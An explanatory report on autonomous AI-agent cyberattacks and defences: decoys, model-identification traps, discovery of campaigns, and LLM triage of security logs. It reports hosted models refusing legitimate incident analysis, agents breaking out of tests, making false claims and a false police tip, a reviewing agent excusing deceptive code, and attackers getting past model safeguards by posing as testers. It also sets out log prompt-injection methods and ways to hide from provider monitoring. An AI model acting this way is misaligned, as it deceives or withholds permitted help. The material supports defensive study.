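| Repair in seconds that fits the error | Only with a model's help | Only for errors its author foresaw | Possible, by staging both the error and the repair | Lasts, and gets faster |

*How well each trace separates an AI agent from the alternatives.*

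Most of the traces that fade are agents' errors, which developers have good reason to train out. Quick error repair should last as a trace because it is something agents do well. But a company's own coding agents also repair their errors in seconds, so quick repair distinguishes an agent from a person but doesn't show whether the agent belongs to an intruder.

How easily a trace can be faked depends mostly on who supplies the evidence. An intruder chooses every comment, label and search term, so these are easy to fake. The intruder has less control over a problem that the defender has set, such as an error the intruder could not have expected or a planted text the intruder has to understand. A defender can therefore get better evidence by creating such problems.

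### Why a rule that catches 90% can be nearly useless

Suppose a company's systems handle a million automated sessions a month, of which 100 are hostile. (All the numbers here are invented.) A rule that looks for agent-like behavior catches 90% of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It produces 90 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alerts are correct.

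A company can plant a decoy, which is a fake credential, file or server that no legitimate user has reason to touch. For example, it might leave an AWS key that grants no access in a settings file. The audit log records any attempt to use the key, so the company can set an alert on it without knowing what normal activity looks like. Suppose there are 100 hostile sessions and about a million harmless ones. If only 30% of the hostile sessions touch the decoy, but only one in 100,000 harmless sessions does, the decoy produces 30 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so an alert is right about 75% of the time.

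| Detector | Hostile sessions caught, of 100 | False alarms | Chance that an alert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for agent-like behavior | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| One decoy | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Three decoys that work independently | 66 | 30 | 69% |
| One decoy that the company's own agents sometimes open | 30 | 100 | 23% |

The decoy does better because its false alarms are a thousand times rarer, which matters more than the attacks it misses. Adding more decoys catches some of the attacks that one decoy misses, but fewer than the third row suggests, because an intruder who recognizes one decoy will probably recognize others of the same kind.

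The last row assumes that one harmless session in 10,000 touches the decoy. This could happen in a company whose coding agents search widely for a password when a task needs one. Such a company has to tell its agents to leave the decoy alone, but an intruder who reads those instructions could then learn about the decoy.

Defenders could combine the two detectors by trusting a decoy alert more if the session also behaves like an agent. This would work well if harmless visits to the decoy came from people, but it adds little if they come from the company's own agents, because those visits show agent signals too. Elastic advises defenders to use agent signals as context alongside outcomes and never as the sole reason to block something.

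### Will agents learn to avoid decoys?

A decoy server, or honeypot, also lets a defender watch what an intruder does next, as Amazon's did in October 2026.

Defenders have started using language models to run honeypots. *Honeyval* (2026) tested model-run web servers and one that follows fixed rules against several hacking agents. The model-run servers held most of the agents for longer, and most of the agents failed to recognize them as fake. In most pairings, the model-run server was also cheaper to run than the agent attacking it. The agents had one cost advantage, which was that they could write a short program to send many requests, while the server had to call its model to answer each one.

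A language model running a honeypot can write convincing replies, but some parts of a real server are harder to fake. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, finds that a model cannot hide the network behavior that gives the machine away, imitate the timing of a real system, or produce the traffic and files that real use would create. An attacking model can check for these gaps. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports other researchers' finding that a hacking agent called Rouxii correctly identified common open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues to look for, and in 19% without them.

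Honeypots built from public software will probably stop fooling well-prepared agents. A fake key among real ones in a working system may fool them for longer, because it has no network behavior to give it away. Decoys can also help after an intruder starts to suspect them. Some researchers have built agents that skip suspected honeypots, and these agents may also skip real machines.

### Traps that only a model would answer

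In late 2024, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* hid instructions to AI visitors in a decoy server so that an agent would obey them and reveal itself. This technique, called prompt injection, now works poorly. Pasquini and colleagues tried a published injection on five recent models, asking each to report its name, and none gave its real name in 30 runs. The agent recognized the trick during the attack in every run they analyzed, and in 12 of 21 runs it went on to call the machine a trap.

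Their alternative is to make the service itself ask which model the visitor runs on. One of their honeypots is a fake server that holds access keys for electrical substations and uses a real protocol for connecting agents to tools. The visitor has to name its model before it opens a session. It must then write an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change, as a company with strict procedures might require. The same five models gave their true names in 14 of 15 runs, and no agent treated the question as hostile during the attack.

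Agents often give several names. In the wider test, with 15 models, 32% of runs included at least one false name, usually that of a retired model. A copy of Grok-4.6 connected 123 times under 69 labels and used its true name once. Pasquini and colleagues found that after removing known placeholders and retired models, the first plausible name was correct in 89% of runs.

A program can also try to identify the model from its written answers. It breaks them into sequences of two to five characters, scores how characteristic each sequence is, averages the scores into a profile, and picks the known model with the most similar profile. This method alone was correct 45% to 54% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing among 15 models. On the two traps that collected both declared names and written answers, accuracy rose to between 90% and 92% when the program used the declared name and relied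 on the writing only if there was no valid name.

A separate trap identifies the harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its actions. Some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it, so a login attempt with a shortened password reveals which harness the visitor uses. The trap also leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the visitor gives up. The trap identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

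Lying easily defeats the first test. When the operators' instructions told six models to give a false name, they complied in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of the writing test fell only from 81% to 77%. Pasquini and colleagues propose believing a name only if they already have writing samples from that model, which brings accuracy back to 79%. But all three false names in the experiment belonged to models outside their collection, and the rule would still accept a false name from inside it. An attacker could also have a second model rewrite the answers, which the experiment did not test.

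Every visitor in these tests was an AI agent, so the results measure how well the traps tell one agent from another, not how often a person or a script would pass for one. A person who wanted the keys could type a model's name and paste in text from a chat assistant. The researchers have also put a few traps on the internet, and one identified a model and a harness that neither the traps nor the tests had included. Every trick becomes less useful once it is published, so they also built a system in which AI agents design new traps, attack them and revise them.

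### When does it matter that the attacker is an AI?

The first response hardly depends on whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. Revoking a stolen credential or isolating a machine works the same way against both, and the experts TechTarget interviewed about JADEPUFFER recommended familiar defenses, applied faster. Asking the question too early can even do harm, as it may have when OpenAI's responders traced the June port sweep to a test and let it continue.

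Once the response has begun, whether the intruder is an AI agent affects how much time a defender can expect to have. The 3AM intruder retried within two minutes but took longer to start new tasks, which suggests that a person was still deciding what to do next. If no such pauses appear, the defender should assume that the intruder has already tried every credential it found, and revoke them all at once.

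A defender should also read an agent's account of its work differently from a human criminal's. Human criminals lie about stolen data too, but an agent can make a false statement without anyone intending to lie. A company that took JADEPUFFER's comment about a backup as proof might have paid for data that no longer existed.

Knowing which model an attack uses can help stop it. Trend Micro, a security company, pointed out in January 2026 that malware that uses a hosted model to write its code stops working when the provider revokes its API key. A victim who can identify the provider therefore knows whom to contact. This doesn't help if the attacker runs an open-weight model.

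If the attacker is a stray agent, its owner may be willing to help. But "AI agent" could describe too many culprits for an owner to recognize its own, as OpenAI's slowness in July showed. A victim who suspects that an agent escaped from a test should therefore also publish the addresses and server names seen in the attack.

The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) warns that AI complicates attribution and advises companies to preserve AI-related evidence. That probably means keeping the exact text and time of each command. A summary that records only "failed login, then successful login" would omit the evidence of JADEPUFFER's quick repair.

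## How did the known attacks come to light?

An autonomous attack leaves records with several organizations, not just the victim. Hugging Face found the July 2026 intrusion through its own alerts, and Anthropic found the GTG-1002 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its model. Outside researchers have uncovered other operations, often because an attacker made a mistake.

### Who holds which records

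The victim can see what happened inside its own systems to the extent that it had logging turned on, and it is often the only party that knows whether an action was legitimate. It can't see the attacker's instructions or what the attacker does to anyone else.

A cloud provider handles requests from all its customers, so it can notice patterns too faint for any one customer to detect, as Microsoft did with Storm-0940's failed sign-ins. But it often doesn't know what a customer intended. In the AWS attack of November 2025, only the customer could have confirmed that the test user's requests were not its own.

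The company whose model the attacker uses is best placed to see the attacker's plan. A model doesn't remember earlier requests, so the software that runs the agent usually has to send the goal, the list of tools and the results so far each time it needs a decision. The company therefore receives the attacker's instructions and much of what the agent found. However, it can't easily check whether claims in the instructions are true, which is why GTG-1002's operators could pose as security testers.

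Attackers also use ordinary services. According to Unit 42, an operator known as knaithe sent orders to an AI agent through the messaging app Telegram, and the agent looked for targets with FOFA, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. Security researchers also search for vulnerable machines, so a search doesn't show whether the user is an attacker, and the search company doesn't learn what the user does with the results.

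| Party | What it can see | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Activity and harm in its own systems, where logging is on | The attacker's instructions and other victims |
| Cloud provider | Patterns across many customers | Knowledge of what each customer intended |
| Model company | Instructions, and results returned to the model | Proof that the instructions are honest, and any work done on other models |
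| Host of a borrowed service | Files, messages or searches in one account | The purpose, and the rest of the attack |

Many of the known cases come from Google's reports, partly because Google sells cloud services, runs the Gemini models and owns the incident response company Mandiant.

An organization that runs its own agents can read what they wrote and did, but can still miss an attack, as OpenAI did in July. Anthropic was slow to catch a much smaller case from the same month, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police already had the tip, but it was labeled as spam.

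### A server left open

Google published its best-known find on November 16, 2026, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Its researchers had found an internet-exposed staging server, a machine where an attacker prepares tools and collects results. The server held exploit_agent, the system that turns newly released security updates into attacks. Otto reports that the system connects several AI agents to models from leading companies and to others that run locally.

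The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and deleting rival attackers' backdoors. A victim would have seen much less. The logs of one of the French websites that seem to have interested the operator might have recorded an attempt to exploit an unpatched flaw, but they would not necessarily have shown that a model wrote the exploit or that the same system was targeting other sites.

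Google's evidence that the operators speak Russian is a set of comments in the code, which do not identify a group or a state. Comments are easy to fake, but these are better evidence than comments left on a victim's machine because whoever wrote them probably did not expect an outsider to read the configuration file.

The find is weaker evidence of how much damage the system did. Google did not disclose how many organizations the operators had successfully attacked with it (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google does not explicitly establish that an exploit from the framework obtained the stolen data. The password-guessing scripts on the same server could have obtained some of it. Help Net Security reports that a comment in the configuration file describes the project as a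 "pilot", so Google may have found it early.

### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In a second case from Google, in the second quarter of 2026, a suspected criminal broke into an organization's cloud infrastructure and used it as a base for attacking others. The attacker gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of written playbooks. The agents then scanned for weak systems, fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without an operator. In less than six hours, the attacker planned, built and carried out an operation that stole thousands of third-party credentials, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

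It is unclear who first noticed the campaign. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Mandiant's investigators traced it to the attacker, but neither SiliconANGLE nor ITPro says what prompted the investigation. According to CyberInsider, Google's report draws on Mandiant's investigations, its tracking of known attackers and its own platform defenses, so the first sign could have come from any of these. Victims often call in Mandiant after finding a problem themselves, so the victim's own monitoring may have caught the campaign first.

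The owner of the hijacked account was in the best position to stop the operation. The scanning would not have appeared in the cloud audit log, so the owner would have needed network or process monitoring to see it. An alert on the original break-in could have left the owner hours to act, even if the verdict came 40 minutes after the break-in. The third parties had less evidence, because the scans came from a legitimate organization's addresses.

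Google found another exposed server, which ran a platform called Recon. CyberInsider reports that the platform could organize and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. The owners may have had evidence without knowing it, because testing a stolen AWS key usually leaves a request in the owner's audit log.

### Instructions sent to a decoy

Symantec, a security company, set up a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, an attacker's software found it and sent it a complete set of working instructions meant for a real model, as *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes. The instructions were to look for new targets, break into them, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The model could take up to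 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

This was LLMjacking, but the stolen model would have planned the attack as well as saving the attacker money. Symantec could read the plan because the attacker's software has to describe the job to whichever model it uses, which is also why a model company can read such plans. The request included about 74 tool definitions, although the summary in its instructions named only a handful. It also described reading password files as ordinary development work and banned words such as "illegal" and "I can't" from the model's code replies.

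A day later, a second request arrived from another address, asking the model to decode a hidden script. The script installed mining software and erased logs, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A victim who kept logs only on the infected machine could lose them, but copies already sent elsewhere would survive.

The honeypot did not run any of the attacker's tools, so the capture shows what the operators wanted to do, but not whether it worked on a real victim. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were searches for AI services, attempts to use stolen keys, and probes for exposed settings files. These requests are evidence that exposed AI services attract a lot of attention, but they don't reliably indicate how many autonomous agents are operating.

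### How attackers avoid the model company

A company that monitors its own model can sometimes stop an attack before there is a victim. According to SiliconANGLE, an allegedly China-linked group used Gemini to design a tool for automating the early stages of an intrusion, but never finished it, and Google shut down the assets the group was using. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts also suggests that many attackers still use monitored models, although they have several ways to avoid monitoring.

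Attackers can hide their instructions from the company that made a model by running an open-weight model on machines they control. SiliconANGLE reports that another alleged China-linked group, UNC6508, is suspected of running such models inside cloud environments it had broken into. The owner of the cloud account may still notice, because large models need expensive graphics processors, and renting them leaves a record in the audit log and on the bill.

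In September 2026, the security company GreyNoise reported that an attacker had used hundreds of agents to break into at least 440 installations of PaperCut, a program that manages office printing, at 395 identified organizations. The agents ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding software, but used a DeepSeek model. OpenAI's monitoring of its own models would therefore not have covered the agents' reasoning, though DeepSeek might have seen it if the attacker used the company's hosted service.

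Attackers can also use someone else's access to a commercial model by stealing a key. The model company still receives every request, but under the name of an innocent customer. It may notice the volume. In one case, according to Help Net Security, a botnet made millions of calls in about a day before someone revoked the credentials. Banning the account stops the theft but doesn't identify the thief, who can buy more access from underground shops that resell it.

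When an attacker uses a model hosted on someone else's exposed server, the model's maker doesn't see the requests. Sysdig describes an attacker who found such a server running Ollama, a program for hosting models that does not require credentials by default. Sysdig calls this kind of capacity "unmetered and unattributed", since it has no quota or invoice. An attack that makes hundreds of calls therefore doesn't produce the surprising bill that alerts many victims of LLMjacking. The server's owner could record the requests, but an owner who left the server open to everyone probably hasn't set that up.

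The last option is to split the work so that nobody sees enough of it to recognize the attack. GTG-1002's operators did this within Claude, and Anthropic still caught them. Cisco's security research group, Talos, found a platform called Hephaestus whose tasks were worded with neutral verbs, and agents carried out harmless-looking requests without understanding what they were part of.

An attacker who divides the work among several AI companies is harder to catch. Knaithe's agent ran on DeepSeek, and the operator had also set up four other Chinese models. Unit 42 found only limited use of Western tools. The operator used Claude Code to test connections, and folders for developing exploits contained signs of Codex. Anthropic would have seen little more than someone checking that a connection worked. Commercial providers could also see little of what exploit_agent does, because it combines their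 models with local ones and could run the most revealing tasks locally.

### What follows about unseen attacks

Unit 42 knows about knaithe because the agent made the mistake of starting a file server in its home directory, which Unit 42 says exposed the operator's session logs, settings and tools. Outsiders could study at least three operations, knaithe, exploit_agent and Recon, because of an exposed server. A more careful operator using the same agents might not have appeared in any report.

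The known cases are a biased sample of attacks. They include only the attacks that were exposed, and each way of exposing attacks is more likely to catch some kinds of attacker than others.

| What exposed the attack | Examples | Attackers it tends to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms in the victim's systems | Hugging Face | Those whose actions set off several alerts |
| A watched model | GTG-1002 | Those who send their work to a company that monitors it |
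| A server left open | exploit_agent, Recon, knaithe | Those who are careless with their own machines |
| A honeypot | Symantec's agent, ARTEX agents at Amazon's decoys | Those who search the internet for any available target |

An attack also becomes known as an AI attack only if somebody recognizes that an agent was involved. In an extortion case that Unit 42 investigated, the attacker said during negotiations that they had used leading AI models and attack software built around agents. Extortionists gain from sounding formidable, so this claim is weaker evidence than a log. It is consistent with the attack's speed, though, because the attacker finished in less than ten hours what Unit 42 thinks would normally take human operators about two weeks. If the attacker had kept quiet, the victim might have attributed the intrusion to a fast human team. Victims have therefore probably found some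 AI attacks and attributed them to people.

Noisy attacks are easier to discover than quiet ones, so it is hard to tell from the known cases how noisy agents usually are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 100 noisy attacks and 100 quiet ones, and that someone discovered 50 of the noisy ones and five of the quiet ones. Then 91% of the known attacks would be noisy, even though half of all attacks were quiet. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, report that agents in the campaigns they tracked left distinct traces. These traces can help researchers find similar campaigns, but researchers could hardly have tracked a campaign that left none.

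Some of the unseen attackers may be unskilled. An attack can go unseen because the intruder was careful, but also because the victim kept no useful records or nobody read the logs. GreyNoise found PaperCut victims that it could not match to a named organization. Nobody can warn those victims until someone identifies them, however conspicuous the agents were.

The known cases set a minimum on the number of attacks and show that agents can do certain things outside a laboratory, such as building and running a mass theft of credentials within six hours. Conclusions are also more reliable when they hold across several methods of discovery. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and at greater scale. The attacks found through the honeypot, the open servers and the incident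 investigations all fit that description, so it probably isn't a product of any one method. It could still be wrong about attackers who avoid all three.

Treating each incident as independent can also overstate how many different people have learned to attack this way. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* attributes seven incidents to three actors.

Attacks can also go undiscovered for a long time. On September 8, 2026, Google said it had not observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. Ten weeks later it announced exploit_agent. The attackers may have started only after the first report, or Google may have lacked the evidence until it found the server. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the median time between a break-in and its discovery at 14 days, up from 11, but that figure can include only intrusions that someone discovered. In attacks with the BRICKSTORM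 backdoor, intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, according to Google Cloud. An agent that broke in during July 2026 and hid for that long would be discovered around August 2027, when AWS's default 90-day history would no longer include the record of how it got in.

In principle, one could estimate the number of unseen attacks from the overlap between two ways of finding them. Ecologists count animals this way, by marking the ones they catch and checking how many turn up in a second catch. If victims' alarms and outside researchers had each found 20 attacks, and 10 were on both lists, the estimate would be 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 attacks, 10 of them unseen. With only one attack on both lists, the estimate would be 400, with 361 unseen. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. The estimate would be too low if some attackers are good at avoiding every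 kind of discovery, and too high if the lists overlap little because they cover different kinds of attacker. Outsiders can't do this rough calculation at present, because Anthropic and Google name almost none of the victims in their cases.

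## Can defenders' own AI close the gap?

Defenders can also use language models, which read records much faster than analysts can. Hugging Face used models to triage its alerts during the July 2026 attack and to reconstruct it afterwards. Tests published in 2026 give some idea of how often such models make mistakes and how an intruder can mislead them.

### How a model triages alerts

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes a common design in which software retrieves a batch of logs or alerts, puts them into a model's prompt, and asks the model to label them, summarize them or recommend a response.

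Suppose the web shop from the first section has since turned on all its logs, and that its rules fire 40 times one night. Thirty-six of the alerts concern a backup program that keeps failing. The other four look like this:

- At 02:14 the web server starts a command shell.
- At 02:16 the same server opens a file that contains cloud credentials.
- At 02:21 someone uses a role from an address that has never used it before.
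- At 02:23 that role reads three stored secrets.

The software first groups the alerts by machine and identity, so the two alerts from the web server go into one group and the two that share a role go into another. Manivannan and Alharthi built a prototype that investigates visits to a decoy storage bucket and groups records by identity, credential, source address and resource. All four come from fields that the cloud provider fills in, so an intruder can't confuse the grouping by choosing a misleading file name.

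The model then compares each group with known attack stages, often those in MITRE's catalog. A web server that starts a shell fits the stage called execution, and opening the credentials file fits credential access. The model can also combine the two groups into one incident because the strange address began using the role five minutes after the server opened the file. A fixed correlation rule could do this only if its author had foreseen that order of events.

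Finally, the model ranks the results and writes a summary. The analyst sees one paragraph about the web server and the role, including the times and secrets involved, above a line about the backup program. Elastic sells a rule that uses a model to evaluate all the alerts from one machine together, and a separate feature, Attack Discovery, that connects alerts across machines and clusters.

An error early in this process affects every later step. For example, if the software leaves the role's alerts out of the batch, the model can't connect the role to the web server. Giving the model more records doesn't necessarily help. Manivannan and Alharthi warn that an agent free to search the whole audit log will keep fetching records until its context window is full, almost all of them showing harmless activity. Their agent therefore looks only at records close to a decoy visit, so its cost depends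 on how often someone visits the decoy, not on how busy the account is.

A system can connect signals correctly and still rank them incorrectly. Hugging Face's system did this in July, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), a summary of the company's timeline.

Elastic demonstrated Attack Discovery by replaying the Hugging Face attack with mock data it had made from public reports. The replay illustrates what an analyst would see, but Elastic already knew which events belonged to the attack, so the replay is not evidence that the feature would have found it among Hugging Face's real alerts.

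### Rebuilding an attack afterwards

An analyst doing triage has to decide whether an alert deserves attention, while an investigator has to find everything the intruder touched, because a stolen credential that nobody notices will keep working.

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyze. Its analysis agents put them in order, extracted addresses and other traces that defenders could search for elsewhere, listed the credentials involved, and separated real damage from distractions. The recovered actions fell into about 6,280 groups, so a person spending one minute on each group would have needed about 105 hours. Hugging Face estimates that the agents did in hours what would usually take days, which is plausible given those numbers.

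The agents that attacked Hugging Face had cut their stolen data into pieces, compressed it, and scrambled it with XOR, an operation that combines data with a key and restores the original when the same key is applied again. The scrambling hides the data from a plain search for known patterns, such as the "ASIA" at the start of temporary AWS access keys.

The key had leaked into the logs. GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face was using, worked out the encoding and recovered the key, which let the investigators read what they had already stored. According to noze, the plain search had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, so revoking just those would have left the rest usable. Hugging Face avoided that risk by replacing credentials broadly, including those for clusters the agents had not entered directly.

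### When hosted models refuse

Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, which ZenML and noze identify as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Their safeguards blocked the requests, because analyzing an attack means sending the model real attack commands and exploit code. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

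Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safeguards on hosted models. The operators of GTG-1002 got past Claude's safeguards partly by claiming to be security testers, so a provider has good reason not to believe everyone who claims to be investigating an attack.

A provider can make exceptions for users it has vetted. METR hit the same kind of block when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to study the attack, and OpenAI gave it a version without the cyber filters. But METR was working at OpenAI's offices by invitation, and a company that discovers an intruder on a Saturday night may have nobody to ask. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute who co-wrote a post-mortem of the breach, therefore advises companies to test a capable open-weight model before they need one. He doesn't consider an exception process a fallback.

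A useful test is to give the model records from an old incident and check whether it accepts them, how long it takes, and whether it finds what the investigators found. The hardware may be a problem for smaller companies. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a much smaller model would do, and another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", apparently small desktop machines, without costing a fortune. Neither comment is strong evidence, but a company can test this itself in an afternoon.

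Defenders who rely on open-weight models could have weaker models than attackers who have stolen access to the best ones, since the NCSC estimates that open models trail by four to six months. This gap may matter less for reading logs than for finding new flaws. GLM-5.2 was good enough to break the attackers' encoding, even though one of the attacking models was more capable than anything OpenAI had released.

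### How often are the analysis agents wrong?

METR's experience is less encouraging than Hugging Face's. One of its analysis agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people could not have done the work in the time available.

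Asking a second agent to check the first did not reliably help. METR had one agent review another's overly mild account of the deceptive code submission to Hugging Face. The reviewer wrote that the account might have made the behavior sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Two copies of a model are likely to miss the same problems, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

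The two investigations probably differ mostly in how easily people could check the results. Anyone can check whether a decoded credential has the right form, and a company can look up whether it ever issued it. METR was trying to establish why agents had acted as they did, using transcripts that even the people who had them found hard to interpret. Hugging Face also published no error rate, so its agents may have made mistakes that nobody has noticed.

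Some of the confusion comes from the evidence. Lee writes that Hugging Face's records were full of the agents' monologues and of test code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't tell this code from real rootkits. He recommends rebuilding from clean copies rather than trying to reconstruct the attacker's path, parts of which may be hallucinated.

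Two research groups have published test results. Manivannan and Alharthi tested their decoy agent on ten staged scenarios in Amazon's storage service. It reconstructed nine completely, taking four to five minutes each, most of it spent waiting for events to arrive. A model that must fill in ten report fields but has evidence for only six tends to invent the other four in the same confident tone. To address this, their agent builds its final prompt only from what it has observed, and they could trace every claim in its reports to a record.

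The researchers acknowledge that they scored the results themselves and did not compare the agent with anything else. The test also had only ten scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of attacks, nine successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

*HunterAgent* (2026) presents a harder test, in which an agent had to reconstruct attacks from records that an intruder had tampered with. The test used OpTC, a dataset from DARPA, the US defense research agency.

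| What the intruder did to the records | Findings that were correct | Share of the attack found |
|---|---|---|
| Wiped 30% of them | 90% | 82% |
| Also planted fake network records, 5% of the total | 82% | 80% |
| Also suppressed 10% of one source's records of programs starting | 88% | 77% |

In the first row, about one in ten findings is wrong, and planting fake records nearly doubles that share. Fake records mostly lead the defender to investigate events that never happened, while deleting records mostly causes the agent to miss real ones.

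### Text that attackers put in the logs

An intruder can plant text in the logs without breaking into the logging system. As the first section described, the caller chooses file names and the label a program uses to identify itself, and the provider records both unchanged. An analyst would see an odd file name, but a model receives the name as text in its prompt, next to its instructions, and may treat it as one of them. Researchers have used this technique, called prompt injection, against attacking agents, and intruders could use it against a defender's model.

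Manivannan and Alharthi point out that decoys make this worse, because they are meant for intruders to touch. An intruder who can write files to a decoy can write whatever they want the defender's model to read. The model might then repeat the intruder's version of events as fact, search where it has no reason to, or give an analyst false traces to hunt for.

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text works on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. For each test, they made 200 artificial log entries, 120 of them malicious, and added one of four kinds of text to the malicious ones. One kind told the model to ignore its instructions, one claimed to come from someone in authority, one imitated the structure of the log, and one looked like encoded data.

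The order to ignore instructions and the fake encoding almost never worked. When the model only had to label each entry, it never labeled one containing either kind of text as harmless, so it could recognize these attacks when the planted text did not mislead it. The other two kinds of planted text often succeeded. The researchers then added defenses, all of which began by marking the log fields as untrusted data.

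| The model's task | No defense | Fields marked as data | Marked, with suspicious phrases removed | Marked, with fixed answers to choose from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label an entry | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarize it | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

*How often the most effective kind of planted text misled the model.*

Pandey and Bhujang emphasize the average over all four kinds of text, which fell from 27% without defenses to 12% with the strongest one. The table gives a better idea of the risk, because an intruder has no reason to use the kinds that fail. In the table, fixed answers also lose their apparent advantage over removing phrases, although most of the differences between those two columns are within the test's margin of error of seven to nine points.

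Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. The misled model usually left the attack out, played it down, or concluded that nobody needed to act. It rarely called an attack harmless outright, so a company that checks its summaries only for the word "harmless" would miss nearly all of these failures.

The percentages will not carry over to current systems, because GPT-4o mini is an old, small model and real attacks leave many records rather than one. Newer models are better at spotting crude tricks, and the five that Pasquini and colleagues tested all ignored a published injection. But the same models revealed their names when the question looked like part of a normal procedure. An intruder who knows what a company's logs usually look like could try to make an injection look just as routine.

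The danger grows when the model can act. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Pasquini and colleagues, *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, of agents that run IT systems, for example by diagnosing and repairing faults. Manipulated telemetry could steer these agents into harming those systems. Cleaning the telemetry before the agents read it blocked these attacks.

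Manivannan and Alharthi describe a similar precaution for cloud logs. Software would separate the fields that the provider fills in, such as the time and the credential, from those the caller writes. It would then shorten the caller's text, neutralize special characters, and tell the model that the text is data. Their prototype only uses the provider's fields for grouping. It does not yet do the rest, which they say any such system needs before it goes into production.

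A company could go further and delete the caller's text, but it would lose evidence. File names can show what an intruder took, and the comments in JADEPUFFER's commands showed what the agent was trying to do. It seems better to keep the text for human analysts and leave it out of the prompt of any model that can close an alert or change a system.

Shah and Kathrotia also review ways to limit the harm a misled model can cause. One is to have the model only extract facts in a fixed form and let ordinary code decide what to allow. Another is to have the software that runs the agent label each record with its source. A label inside the record doesn't help, because an intruder can write one too. In one study they cite, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check should have flagged.

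Comparing independent records also helps. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, suggests that an agent measure how much logs, performance figures and request traces disagree, and not act when the disagreement exceeds a limit set on clean data. An intruder who invents a reassuring log entry would then also have to fake the network traffic. The survey warns that sources can agree and still be wrong, for example when they share a sensor the intruder controls.

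### Letting software respond

Automated triage can cut the time from action to verdict from about 40 minutes to 13, but somebody still has to act on the verdict, which can take much longer than the triage. On July 19, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests. Software that paused the tests when the alert arrived would have done so two hours and 40 minutes before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets.

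An automatic response can also interrupt legitimate work. After learning it had an intruder, Hugging Face shut down the faulty part of its dataset service and cut off internal network access. It later apologized to users for any disruption. Software that took the same steps on a false alarm would disrupt the service without any security benefit.

Published measurements of the cost of wrongly isolating a system are hard to find, but a company can work out when the risk is worth taking. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is right, *D* the damage that acting immediately prevents, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. An automatic response is worthwhile on average if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/(*C* + *D*). *D* includes only the damage done while a person would have been checking the alert, because the person would have stopped the rest.

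| Automatic action | Cost of a false alarm (*C*) | Damage prevented (*D*) | The alert must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a temporary credential that can read customer secrets | $1,000 | $50,000 | 2% of the time |
| Revoke a temporary credential that can only run AI models | $1,000 | $2,100 | 32% of the time |
| Isolate the main production database | $200,000 | $50,000 | 80% of the time |

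*The costs are invented, except that $2,100 is about what 30 minutes of stolen AI use would cost at the $100,000 a day that Mandiant has seen.*

In the hypothetical company from the fifth section, alerts from the decoy were right 75% of the time, and alerts from the rule for agent-like behavior were right 0.9% of the time. A decoy alert would justify automatically revoking either credential, but not isolating the database. An alert about agent-like behavior would justify none of these actions.

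The main weakness of this calculation is that *p* can change when an intruder knows about the automatic response. The intruder could set off false alarms to make the company shut down its own database, which might suit an extortionist better than encrypting it. HunterAgent's results suggest how far a few fake network records can lower *p*. If a company isolated the database whenever HunterAgent reported an attack, and each report was as reliable as its findings in the test, the fake records would lower *p* from 90%, well above the threshold, to 82%, barely above it.

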